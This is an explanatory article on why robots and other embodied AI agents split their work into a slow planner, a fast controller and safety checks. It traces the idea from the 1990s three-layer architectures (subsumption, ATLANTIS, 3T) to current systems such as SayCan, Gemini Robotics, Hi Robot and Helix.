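# Why embodied AI systems keep separating planning, control and safety checking

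## What planning, control and supervision mean in an embodied agent

An embodied agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, observes its surroundings and acts on them through a body. Engineers tend to build such agents in parts. A slow component decides what to do next, a fast component turns that decision into movement, and a third can stop or change the movement before it does damage. Teams working on quite different machines have ended up with versions of this arrangement. The reason is not obvious, since a single trained network can in principle turn camera images directly into motor commands.

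The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, reserves the word "embodied" for agents with a physical body. Others use it more loosely. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), for example, count Minecraft and Atari games among their "embodied environments" in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*. The looser use works well enough for planning and control, because a character in Minecraft has a position, a limited view and a world that keeps moving while the software computes. It works much less well for safety, because nobody is hurt when a character walks off a cliff, and the game can be restarted.

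### The loop of observing and acting

Whatever the body, the agent runs in a loop. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *Physical AI*, writes one turn of it as

x_t → o_t → a_t → x_{t+1} → o_{t+1}

where x_t is the physical state of the body and its surroundings at step t, o_t is what the sensors register of that state, and a_t is the action. The action changes the state, the new state produces a new observation, and so on.

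The rule that picks the action is the policy: a program or trained network that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In the laboratory's notation, slightly shortened,

a_t ~ π(a_t | o_≤t, m_t, g, c_t)

which means that the action comes from a probability distribution that depends on all the observations so far, on memory m_t, on the goal g and on the constraints c_t that apply at the time. The formula leaves open how many programs π contains. If a single policy receives the whole task and acts without a separate planner, it is a flat policy.

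Someone asks a kitchen robot with one arm and a wheeled base to clear the table. The table holds a few plates, a pan that came off the stove a minute ago and, right beside the pan, a child's plastic cup. The robot's observations are camera images, joint angles and the force on its fingers. Its actions are motor commands. The observations leave out some of what matters. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that an image can show an object's shape and still leave its mass or friction uncertain. An ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature either, so the robot needs to remember that the pan was on the stove, or make a reasonable guess that it may be hot.

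### Planner and controller

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Developers train it mostly on internet data, which would be the source of a reasonable guess about pans. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces motor commands, or key presses in a game. Developers typically make a VLA by training an existing VLM further on demonstrations of the task, as *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the VLM part encodes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, predicts the movements.

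VLM and VLA are kinds of model. Planner and controller are jobs. The planner is the slower component, and it chooses the next subtask or goal. The controller is the faster one, and it turns the current subtask into actions. Tang and colleagues write the division of labour as two functions (strictly, each gives a probability distribution over its outputs):

planner: observation → instruction

controller: observation + instruction → action

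One instruction stays in force while the controller issues many actions. Their planner is a VLM, but their controller is a lighter network, not a VLA, and they train it separately for each game. A planner does not have to be a trained model. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of the same textbook, describes a delivery robot whose top layer is a few lines of code that go through a list of room names, convert each name into coordinates and pass the coordinates to the layer below. That lower layer works only with the coordinates, a position reading and a whisker that detects obstacles. Each layer treats everything beneath it as a "virtual body" that it sends commands to and gets reports from.

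In the kitchen, the planner decides that the cup belongs by the sink and the pan on the stove, and that the cup should go first so that the arm does not have to reach past it with a hot pan. Its output might be "pick up the cup". The controller sets the angle of the wrist, the path of the arm and how hard the fingers press. The boundary between planning and control can move with the detail of the instruction. "Pick up the pan by the handle" specifies where to grip, which "pick up the pan" leaves to the controller, but the added detail only helps if the controller follows it. Steerability is how reliably a controller follows differently worded instructions.

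### Control rate and latency

The control rate is the number of times per second, in hertz (Hz), that a component issues a new output. At a rate of f, each output has to last 1/f seconds. Latency is the delay between an observation and the output based on it. On a real robot, this includes the model's own computing time and, according to *FASTER* (2026), network traffic, the processing before and after the model runs, and memory access.

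A component's latency can be much longer than the time between its outputs. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs a command every 20 milliseconds (50 Hz), while its VLA takes 76 milliseconds to generate actions on a fast graphics card. If the robot waited for a new computation each time, three command deadlines would pass before the first actions were ready.

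The usual remedy is for the model to predict an action chunk, a run of future actions, in one go, but the robot then acts on older camera images. Wen and colleagues work through a case with 100 milliseconds of latency and 50 milliseconds per action, so each chunk arrives two steps late. If the robot pauses for the chunk and then carries out five actions before requesting another chunk, the first action runs two steps after the camera image and the fifth runs six steps after it. The average delay is four steps, or 200 milliseconds. In that time, a child's hand moving at half a metre a second travels 10 centimetres. In general, if the robot carries out H actions per chunk with a latency of L steps, the image is on average (H − 1)/2 + L steps old when an action runs.

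A high control rate therefore does not guarantee quick reactions. A model that outputs a batch of thirty actions once a second keeps an arm moving at 30 Hz but receives new observations of the table only once a second. *vla.simd* (2026) makes the same distinction between the rate at which a model supplies actions and the frequency of feedback.

A planner can usually tolerate more delay than a controller, because the right order of actions, such as moving the cup before the pan, seldom changes within two seconds. When it does change, for example because a child has walked up to the table, the planner's current instruction is out of date and only a faster component can respond in time.

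### What a check could catch, and where

Different mistakes appear at different points between the request and the motors. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) places forbidden goals and unsafe task sequences at the planner, feasibility problems at the middle level, and collisions and loss of stability at the controller.

Suppose the kitchen planner outputs "put the pan on the floor" while a child is nearby. Every movement that follows could be smooth and free of collisions, but the instruction itself is a mistake. Catching it requires a semantic safety check, which is a judgement, usually by a language-capable model, of whether an instruction or plan is harmful in its context. Now suppose the output is "move the pan to the stove", which is sensible, but the arm's path runs through the spot where the child is leaning. Reading the instruction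 would not reveal that. A safety filter could catch it, because it compares commands with measured distances and blocks or minimally changes any that would break stated physical limits.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a physical filter and a model that reasons about context cannot replace each other. The filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context, and the model cannot enforce anything in real time. But they think the two can share information. In one example, a child walks towards a robot that is carrying a hot pan. They propose converting "hot object near a child" into a keep-out zone of 1.0 metre, instead of the 0.3 metres that ordinary collision avoidance would use. The fast physical filter can then enforce the wider zone without any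 representation of heat.

After the robot moves, a completion check tests whether the current subtask is finished and determines when control returns to the planner. Gao and colleagues stress that successful motions do not establish that a task is complete. For example, the robot may close its fingers, lift its arm and move it to the sink even though the cup has slipped and is still on the table.

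### Four supervisory powers

A supervisory layer is any component that selects, times, approves, blocks or replaces another component's actions. These functions are easy to confuse because one box in a diagram often performs more than one of them.

A planner normally selects subtasks, and in a minimal design it does nothing else. It outputs "pick up the cup" but cannot decide when the attempt is over or stop the arm partway through.

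One component can choose a subtask while another decides when it ends. In Tang and colleagues' design, the planner chooses the instruction, but the controller estimates at every step the probability that the instruction is complete. The planner gives the next instruction only after the controller signals completion. In the textbook's delivery robot, two layers share this decision. The middle layer signals arrival once the robot is close enough to its target, but the top layer sets a limit of 200 steps, after which the attempt ends wherever the robot is. A controller that wrongly reports completion can change the course of the task, even though it doesn't choose the subtasks. If the kitchen controller signals "done" after the cup has slipped, the planner moves on to the pan, and the arm carries the hot pan past a cup that should no longer be there.

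Vetoing means refusing an action without supplying another. Kim and colleagues propose a "decision gate" that screens plans and blocks risky ones, then either returns the task to the planner for another attempt or sends the user a request for clarification. They deliberately keep the gate separate from the planner. It could reject "put the pan next to the cup" repeatedly, but it could not output "put it on the stove" instead.

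Replacing an action means substituting a different one, such as a slower movement or a path further to the left. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) formalizes the difference between veto and replacement. A shield restricts a controller to guarantee a stated requirement. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses. A post-shield either lets the controller's chosen action through or returns others in its place.

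The power to replace an action includes the power to veto it, since the original action never runs. In principle a system could have only the veto, but a pure veto is hard to achieve on a moving body because the motors have to do something, even if that is only to hold still. Blocking a sentence causes a short delay, while blocking a motor command can leave an arm in mid-air holding a hot pan. The delivery robot in *Hierarchical Control* can steer but cannot stop, so vetoing "straight ahead" would require a left or right turn instead. A safety filter therefore normally has a substitute ready. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a safety filter as a monitor, a rule for intervening and a fallback policy. The substitute is called a fallback controller when it is a simple, well-tested controller that takes over if the main one may become unsafe.

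### Two senses of "upper"

One layer in these systems can be higher than another in two senses. It can be more abstract, working with goals, objects and the order of tasks while the lower layer works with joint angles, or it can have more authority, meaning that it can override the other layer. Diagrams often put the planner at the top, and reading them as a chain of command, though natural, confuses the two senses.

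The kitchen robot could have a collision stop, a small program that halts the arm whenever a sensor registers something too close. This program works at the lowest level of abstraction, with no information about tables, cups or what anyone asked for, but it has the highest authority. If a hand comes too close while the arm is following the planner's instruction to take the cup to the sink, the arm halts, and no further instruction from the planner will move it.

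| Component | What it works with | Power it holds | Abstraction | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The request, the objects, their order | Selects the subtask | High | Low |
| Controller with a "done" signal | The current subtask, images, joint angles | Ends the subtask | Low | Low |
| Semantic safety check | The proposed instruction and its context | Vetoes | High | High, before motion starts |
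| Collision stop | Distances | Vetoes, and substitutes a halt | Low | Highest |

*RoboAssist* (2026), a surgical assistant robot, uses this arrangement explicitly. Its runtime supervisor does no planning. When triggered, it ends the current skill, blocks all further motion commands and overrides two other safety layers until someone restarts the robot from outside. A supervisor of this kind can stop any movement but cannot carry out a task, such as clearing a plate from a kitchen table.

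### What would count as independent recurrence

The claim that teams keep building the same thing combines several claims, some of which may be true and others false. One is that a slow planner and a fast controller keep appearing as separate components. Another is about which of the two performs the completion check. The semantic check on plans and the physical override each raise a separate question, and a game-playing agent might need neither.

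A component counts as recurring across systems only if it does the same job with the same authority in each. Labels are a poor guide, since a "high-level module" may be a planner in one system and a monitor in another. Even the split between slow and fast modules can be stronger or weaker. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes designs in which two networks exchange internal numerical representations from designs in which the planner passes on something a person could read, such as a subtask or a short program, and developers can train the two parts separately. Only the second kind is a clear case of separate planning.

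When the same part recurs in several systems, the cases are independent to the extent that the teams did not take it from one another or from a common source. Tang and colleagues connect their own split to earlier work in robotics and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Their game agents can therefore show that the pattern carries over to games, but not that anyone discovered it independently. Shared features are harder to spot than citations. Kim and colleagues warn that models from different makers may have training data, design choices and evaluation methods in common. They worry that a safety check will then make the same mistakes as the model it checks, but the overlap is just as much of a problem for anyone counting independent cases. Two teams that start from a VLM, which is good at sentences but slow at motor commands, face the same problem and may well both add a fast controller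 without having read each other's work.

The best evidence would come from teams that shared no staff, literature or pretrained models, worked under different constraints, and added a part only after trying to do without it. Such cases are probably rare because researchers in this field read each other's papers within days, so most teams will be only partly independent. Experiments that remove one part and keep the rest avoid some of this problem, because they measure what the part contributes regardless of who thought of it first.

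## The three-layer robots of the 1990s

In the 1980s, builders of mobile robots tried planning with very little fast reaction, and then fast reaction with no planning. Around 1990, several of them combined the two and added a third component between them. Their robots are good evidence of what each part is for, because the builders had seen robots fail without it. The robots are weaker evidence that the design was discovered independently, because many of the builders knew each other.

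### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, the standard design was sense-plan-act. A sensing system turned sonar or camera readings into a world model, a stored description of the surroundings. A planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried it out. Information flowed only from sensing to planning to execution. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Erann Gat compares the plan to a computer program, because writing it was the hard and interesting part and running it was supposed to be easy.

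Robots that planned before acting had two problems. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. And if one step went wrong, the robot carried on with the next. A robot that was supposed to turn left at the third door, but missed one and turned at the fourth, would follow the rest of its plan in the wrong corridor. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop.

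Plans of this kind also handled repetition badly. A classical plan is in effect a proof that a certain sequence of changes leads to the goal. *Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture* (Elsaesser and Slack, 1994) gives the example of a robot putting one foot in front of the other until it reaches a door. Nobody knows in advance how many steps that takes, so the planner has no definite sequence to reason about.

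### Subsumption

Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that researchers had divided the problem the wrong way. They split it into sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control, so a robot could not run until they had built every piece. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed dividing it by behaviour instead, in a design called subsumption. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Further levels, up to 7, were to add maps, plans and reasoning about objects. Each level forms a complete control system with those below it, and Brooks never altered level 0 after debugging it.

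In subsumption, every layer consists of small programs, called modules, that send each other messages along "wires". A higher, more abstract layer takes over by interfering with the wires of a lower one. It can inhibit a message, which means blocking it on the way out of a module, or suppress it, which means replacing it with a different one on the way into the next module.

The programs were simple. One level-0 module treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. If the total became significant, another module moved the robot away. A separate module halted the robot if something was straight ahead. Level 1 chose a new heading every ten seconds or so, and the same forces adjusted it to avoid obstacles. The physical robot ran for some hours without a collision, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles around it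 were slow. Level 2 was still unfinished and used a sonar program in place of the planned vision system.

This was a great improvement on robots that stood still while they planned, but problems appeared with harder tasks. Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert, a subsumption robot, to fetch soda cans from offices. Herbert was impressive but very unreliable, and Gat found no record of it ever completing a retrieval without a mistake.

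Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried the design and published their experience in 1991, thought the main problem was a lack of modularity. Upper layers accessed the internals of lower ones, so nobody could design a layer independently, and a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had suggested that behaviours should communicate less and rely on sensing each other's effects. Hartley and Pipitone found that this seldom worked, because nearly identical situations can call for different actions depending on what the robot is in the middle of doing.

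They also complained that the ranking of behaviours was sometimes artificial, and that the low level should sometimes override the high one. This is the same confusion between abstraction and authority, built into the way the modules were wired together. Brooks's own robot partly avoided it, because the module that halted the robot kept running underneath levels 1 and 2. But subsumption could combine behaviours only by having one override another, so the complaint was serious. Gat, who reports it, was building a competing design, but the quoted passages are specific enough to be hard to dismiss.

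One solution, used in a small 1989 robot called Tooth, was to have the upper layers give input or advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. Tooth collected styrofoam cups and brought them to a light bulb, using two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It ran dozens of trials without failing, though its task was much easier than Herbert's. But nobody could give it a different task without rewriting its program.

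### SSS, ATLANTIS and 3T

According to Gat, at least three groups working "more or less independently" solved this problem in much the same way at about the same time. Connell led one, Gat another and Peter Bonasso the third. Each group arrived at a design with a reactive controller, a slow "deliberator" and a "sequencer" between the two.

The controller holds a library of simple behaviours, such as following a wall or going through a doorway. The sequencer chooses which of them is active, sets its parameters and responds when it doesn't have the intended effect. It keeps a record of what the robot has already tried, but doesn't search through possible futures. The deliberator does that, along with anything else that takes a long time. It is roughly a planner in the sense used so far, but can also include other slow work such as image processing.

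| System | Fast layer | Middle layer | Position of the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS (Connell) | Conventional motor-control loops | Subsumption | Inside the control loop |
| ATLANTIS (Gat) | Reactive behaviours | Sequencer modelled on James Firby's | Gives advice when the sequencer starts it |
| 3T (Bonasso and others) | Reactive skills | Firby's sequencer | Hands tasks down to the sequencer |

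The systems differed most in which layer was in charge. In Connell's SSS, the symbolic top layer took part directly in control. In *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, Gat (1992) objects that this can slow the robot's reactions, and notes that SSS needed a special table of contingencies to bypass the top layer when speed mattered.

ATLANTIS reversed the relationship. Its sequencer started the planner, could terminate it early, and treated its output as advice. In one simulated run, the robot had collected green and blue rocks and still needed red ones. The planner, running in the background, calculated that the robot had too little fuel to fetch them and get home, and the sequencer followed its advice to refuel first. On the way, the robot drove around an obstacle that its vision system had missed, without involving the planner. The planner had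 no supervisory powers and couldn't even select the next subtask unless the sequencer followed its advice. Gat reports that a robot could still do useful work with the planning layer removed.

In 3T, the planner was again the top layer. It produced an ordered list of tasks, and the sequencer broke each one down into sets of skills, started them and waited for signals that they had worked. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, give cycle times of milliseconds for the skills, tenths of a second for the sequencer and seconds to tens of seconds for the planner. They also report that they could often leave the planner out. A robot that searched for people by shirt colour and one that picked up hundreds of pieces of trash both used only the two lower layers. The planner was more useful in an office building, where a blocked hallway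 might force a detour too long to meet the deadline, and on a simulated space station with a day's list of repairs.

The three groups agreed on the parts but disagreed about authority. Even the agreement on parts was somewhat looser than "three layers" suggests, since half the applications that Bonasso and colleagues describe in detail ran on two. Designs with three layers could also differ in how they divided the work. Bonasso and colleagues discuss a contemporary three-layer design by George Saridis that follows quite different principles, with a neural network at the top that looks for the sequence of actions most likely to succeed.

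### How independent were the three groups?

The three-layer designs were not entirely independent. Gat wrote in 1992 that Connell had developed SSS independently, but described ATLANTIS as the "direct intellectual descendent" of a complete architecture in Firby's work on Reactive Action Packages, or RAPs, a system for choosing among known ways of doing a task. Firby had set this out in a 1989 doctoral thesis, which Gat credits with the earliest description of the three-layer design. Gat therefore extended an existing design. In the 1992 paper, Gat also thanked Brooks, Firby, Marc Slack and David Miller for discussions, and Firby and Slack had written some of the robot's control software.

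The evidence from Bonasso's work is more mixed. The first version of his architecture, in *Integrating Reaction Plans and Layered Competences Through Synchronous Control* (1991), drew on subsumption and on "universal plans", which work out in advance what to do in every situation. It used a different programming language from Firby's. Bonasso's group later switched to RAPs. Their ability to swap in Firby's sequencer suggests that their own had been doing a similar job, which is a point in favour of real convergence. But Gat wrote in 1992 that Bonasso's architecture and ATLANTIS shared many intellectual roots. By 1997 Bonasso, Firby, Gat, Miller and Slack were writing a paper together, in which they wrote that ATLANTIS and 3T are similar because the two "grew out of the same work".

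Connell's work is the best evidence that the three-layer design was developed independently. Connell, who built Herbert, came from the subsumption side and kept subsumption as the middle layer, adding motor control below it and symbolic reasoning above. But Connell knew the same two unsuccessful designs as everyone else. It seems fairer to count two lines of development, Firby's and Connell's, and a partial third in Bonasso's first system, than to count three full ones.

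The same people were prominent in saying that the field agreed. *Issues on building software for hardware agents* (Hexmoor and Kortenkamp, *Knowledge Engineering Review*, 1995) reported that a "surprising consensus" on three layers was emerging among the small community applying AI to robots. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp had chaired a symposium on the subject, so they were well placed to know, but Kortenkamp also co-wrote the 3T paper. Elsaesser and Slack had reported an emerging consensus a year earlier, citing seven works, at least four of them by people who later co-wrote the 3T paper.

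The consensus could still be right, since people may adopt a colleague's sequencer because it works. In a later review, *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson treats "convergent evolution" among designs as strong evidence that their common features are useful, but also warns that a useless feature can spread because it comes with a well-known design. We can't tell from the 1990s robots whether their common features spread because they were useful or because they came with well-known designs. Whether these robots count as independent discovery depends partly on how they compare with later cases.

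The agreement also had limits at the time. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp compare the middle layer to a differential, the gearing that lets two wheels turn at different speeds, but say nobody yet understood how the layer worked. They also name an exception in Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents that was being used to combine deliberation and reaction without layers.

### Why three? Gat's explanation from internal state

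Gat attributed the three layers to differences in internal state, which is whatever a program stores from one moment to the next. A controller should store nothing, or as little as possible. A sequencer stores memories of the past, and a deliberator stores predictions about the future.

The two failures of sense-plan-act fit this account well. A world model records how things were at the last sensor reading, and a plan contains predictions of how they will be. Even the robot's place in the plan is a kind of prediction, because being at step five implies that steps one to four worked. The robot makes mistakes when the information it has stored no longer matches the world.

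Subsumption avoided the mismatch by storing very little, but this made robots more vulnerable to missed sensor readings. Sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot without memory may then drive into it, whereas one that remembers the wall from a second ago can assume it is still there. Gat's solution is to keep memory and prediction but use them only for things that change slowly enough. The planner works with rooms and routes, which tend to stay put, and leaves the exact position of a chair to the controller.

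This explains why one might sort programs into three kinds, but Gat relies on speed to explain why the kinds should be separate components. The programs that worked on real robots happened to fall into three groups: fast ones that stored almost nothing, slow ones that searched through possible futures, and fairly fast ones in between. Gat says the guidelines come from observing robots and their environments, not from theory. A program that predicted the future quickly would fit the account badly, because its speed would put it in the controller while its predictions would put it in the deliberator.

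Gat also says the separation would be unnecessary if the planner were fast enough relative to how quickly its environment changes, because the controller could then contain the planner. The robot could make a new plan after every observation, so outdated plans and failed steps would do little harm. It would still need memory for the vanishing wall, but that memory would not need a separate layer.

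Whether planning is fast enough depends on the robot as well as the computer. Robbie, a large outdoor test vehicle for Mars exploration that ran ATLANTIS, drove at about two metres a minute and calculated a new direction about three times a minute, so it covered about 67 centimetres between calculations. At one metre a second, it would have covered 20 metres with the same software. Gat found that nobody in the 1990s could build planners fast enough for realistic environments. The same question arises for current two- and three-speed robots, which have much faster computers but also much larger models.

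### Alfred

The most detailed example in Gat's chapter is Alfred, a cylindrical robot 12 inches across with a ring of twelve sonars. It entered two events at a 1993 robot contest run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The controller ran on a small computer inside the robot. The sequencer and deliberator ran on an Apple laptop strapped on top and connected by a slow serial cable.

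One routine in the controller was always running. It went through these cases in order and acted on the first that applied:

1. If the robot hits something while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. If it hits something while moving backward, stop for a few seconds.
3. If there is an obstacle very close in front, stop.
4. If there is an obstacle somewhat further off, slow down.
5. Otherwise, speed up gradually to the maximum.

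In the last two cases, a single echo slowed Alfred down, but only a series of clear readings sped it up again. It therefore stayed slow in cluttered areas, where many echoes went missing.

Alfred used all three layers in the "deliver the coffee" event. It was given a complete map of a maze but not its starting position. The controller drove towards the nearest object. The sequencer tested whether the object was a wall by having the robot follow it for two metres, then recorded every turn the wall made. The deliberator compared the turns with the map, trying every possibility until only one location fitted, which was feasible because the maze was small. Alfred then searched the places where the coffeepot might be, and a person told it when it was close because it had no sensor for detecting one. It was the only robot to finish. In the other event, "escape from the office", Alfred came second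 without any planning. It tried three possible door positions in turn and gave up on each after a time limit.

Alfred's safety routine, like the kitchen robot's collision stop, had the lowest level of abstraction but the highest authority, so no instruction from the laptop could make Alfred drive into an obstacle it had detected. The routine was part of the controller rather than a separate layer. Elsaesser and Slack made the same choice in their design, relying on skills that are always active to protect the robot because the sequencer was too slow. The third component in these robots was the sequencer, so the three layers of the 1990s do not correspond one for one to a planner, a controller and a separate safety layer.

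The closest thing to a semantic safety check was in the planner that Elsaesser and Slack used, which could account for how other agents might spoil a plan. If a repair needed a door to stay open, the planner could predict that a person might close it and add a step to put up a notice. This check protected the plan more than the person, and again it was not a separate component.

Alfred's layers weren't cleanly separated either. By Gat's own principles, backing up after a collision belonged in the sequencer. But Alfred detected collisions from a rise in motor current, and by then the drive mechanism was under strain. Stopping would not have relieved the strain, so Alfred had to back up quickly, and Gat put that response in the controller.

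### Controllers that detect their own failures

A sequencer can only react to a failure if another component signals it. Gat's rule, which comes from Firby, is that a controller should "fail cognizantly", meaning that it may fail but should detect that it has. Alfred's wall-following behaviour is an example. When the sonar lost the wall, the robot kept to its last good heading, and it stopped if it travelled more than two metres without a valid reading.

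Gat's 1992 paper gives two reasons for the rule. It is much easier to write a program that detects its failures than one that never fails, and a robot that detects a failure can try something else. Unreliable methods can then add up to a reliable one. Suppose a robot has three ways of grasping a cup, and each fails 30% of the time, independently of the others. If the robot detects every failure and moves on to the next method, it ends up without the cup in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. With the same three methods, that rises to 6% if it misses one failure in ten, and to about 18% if it misses half of them.

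The 3T robots responded to failures at several levels. When an arm failed on the simulated space station, the sequencer switched to the other arm and the planner changed the assignments for later tasks. After enough failures, the planner canceled the day's work and sent the robot back to its dock.

Designers disagreed about what should count as a failure. Gat's later programming language defined one normal result for each action and treated everything else as failure. Bonasso and colleagues preferred RAPs, which allow for several outcomes, because they thought success and failure become harder to tell apart as tasks get more complex. A robot that clears four of the five plates from a table has partly succeeded, and the sequencer still has to decide what to do next.

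## How a slow model directs a fast controller in current robots

In 1990s robots, the sequencer could react to a failure only after the robot had tried an action. In SayCan (2022), a system from Google and its sister company Everyday Robots, the lower layer estimated its chances of success beforehand, and these estimates limited what the planner could choose.

SayCan's planner was a large language model that took only text. Ahn and colleagues, who describe the system in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave it a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "find a sponge". For each skill, the robot calculated

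score = p(description | request) × p(success | current state, skill)

The first factor came from the language model and measured how well the description fitted as the next step towards the request. The second came from a value function, a network that uses the camera image to estimate how likely the robot is to complete the skill from where it is. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, added that skill's description to the text and repeated the calculation until "done" scored highest.

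Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives "pick up the vacuum cleaner" 0.5 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3. There is a sponge on the counter but no vacuum cleaner in sight, so the value function gives the vacuum cleaner 0.01 and the sponge 0.8. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.005 and 0.24, so the robot goes for the sponge. The planner cannot override the value function, so an estimate near zero from this less abstract layer works almost like a veto.

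Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests in a mock kitchen. It chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of the requests and completed 74% of the requests. Without the success estimates, the share of suitable sequences fell to 67%. The estimates mattered so much partly because the language model received no images and had no other information about the room. Planners that take images can detect whether an object such as a vacuum cleaner is present, and newer systems have mostly dropped the estimates.

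### Planners that send language: Gemini Robotics and Hi Robot

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics line pairs a VLA with a planner that the company calls an embodied reasoning (ER) model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the current VLA on 10 November 2026, and Google DeepMind's product page of the same name still describes two models with separate roles. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) explains in detail how the two models work together in a 2025 version.

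In the team's main example, someone asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and decides which clothes are suitable. It then sends the VLA an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides this into steps of a few seconds each, starting with picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can divide these steps further into motions like "close the gripper" before it outputs motor commands. Once the planner determines that the jacket is packed, it sends the next instruction.

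The planner receives the request, camera images and the results of tools such as web search, and it outputs instructions and decisions about when a step is over. The VLA receives one instruction and the images, and it outputs motor commands, sometimes after some written reasoning. Both models start from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, explains that Google fine-tuned them on different data for their different roles. The VLA is the smaller model, and its data included thousands of tasks on three kinds of robot, along with text, images and video from the internet.

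The VLA evidently does some planning too. In one trial, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next line of reasoning was to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and no separate planner was involved. The VLA lacks the planner's wider knowledge and access to tools, which the Gemini Robotics Team attributes to the VLA's smaller size and specialization in actions.

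Because the models communicate in language, the team could change the planner without changing the VLA. The failure rate was 44.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the planner, and 22% with ER 1.5. Most of the difference came from wrong plans or instructions, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. Failures by the unchanged VLA also fell, from 13% to 9%. Perhaps ER 1.5 wrote instructions that were easier to follow, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

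The controller is just as easy to replace. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), developers register a vision-language-action model (VLA), or a set of navigation commands, as a tool that the planner can call. Google tested this planner with a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. A person can replace the controller only because people can follow the planner's output.

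The newer planner also works out the next step while the robot is moving, which avoids a pause between steps. It now judges whether a task is possible, which SayCan left to the lower layer. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help. Making this judgement gives the planner more freedom, but it can only guess from experience what the controller can do.

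Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, used the same channel in Hi Robot (Shi and colleagues, 2025). The planner, a VLM with about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), issued short commands such as "pick up one slice of bread", and the company's VLA, π0, carried them out. The planner produced a new command every second, or immediately if the user spoke. If someone said "that's not trash" while the robot was clearing a table, the next command would take the remark into account. Few recordings contain such remarks, so Shi and colleagues cut demonstrations into short labelled skills and had another VLM invent requests and interruptions to which each skill would be a sensible response.

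Later in 2025, the company used a single network, π0.5, for both jobs. It generates the next subtask as text, then the 50 actions that make up the next second of movement. Because it has no separate planner, π0.5 is strictly speaking a flat policy, even though it still includes a language step. Its designers evidently thought one network could do both jobs at the speeds they needed.

### Planners that send numbers: Helix and GR00T

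Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, introduced *Helix* in February 2025. Helix has two networks, System 2 (S2) and System 1 (S1), named after psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. S2 is a vision-language model (VLM), and S1 is a much smaller policy that controls the arms, hands, torso and head.

In one test, Figure told a robot to "Pick up the desert item" with a toy cactus among the objects in front of it. The slow model, S2, takes the instruction, a camera image, and the positions of the wrists and fingers, and outputs a latent vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning outside the two networks. The fast controller, S1, receives this vector but not the words. It combines the vector with its own processing of the camera image and outputs target positions 200 times a second, which bring the nearer hand to the cactus and close the fingers around it. Meanwhile,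 S2 keeps running on a separate processor and overwrites the vector whenever it has a new one.

Figure splits the work between two models because, in its view, vision-language models (VLMs) are general but slow, and fast robot policies are not general. S2, the VLM, is meant to contribute what it learned from the internet, such as which toys belong in a desert, while S1, the fast policy, is meant to provide speed.

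To train Helix, people operated robots remotely for about 500 hours. A VLM then labelled each recorded clip with an instruction that would have produced the movement. Training adjusted S1 and S2 together. When S1's output differed from the operator's action, the correction passed back through the vector into S2 and changed what S2 put there. Nobody specified what the numbers in the vector should represent, so they came to represent whatever helped S1 copy the operators.

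The company's second reason for the split is that its engineers can work on each network separately. This is harder to reconcile with how the networks are trained. If engineers replace S2 with a different VLM, the old S1 won't be able to use the new vectors until they train the two together again, whereas Google swapped its planner without any joint retraining.

In the original Helix, S2 is only partly a planner. It works out what "desert item" refers to, but the person has already chosen the subtask. S1, the faster network, estimates how much of the task is complete, and this estimate provides the signal for moving on. S2 does more in Helix 02. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes it as putting behaviours in order, and it handles instructions like "Carry the bowls to the counter" that involve walking as well as grasping.

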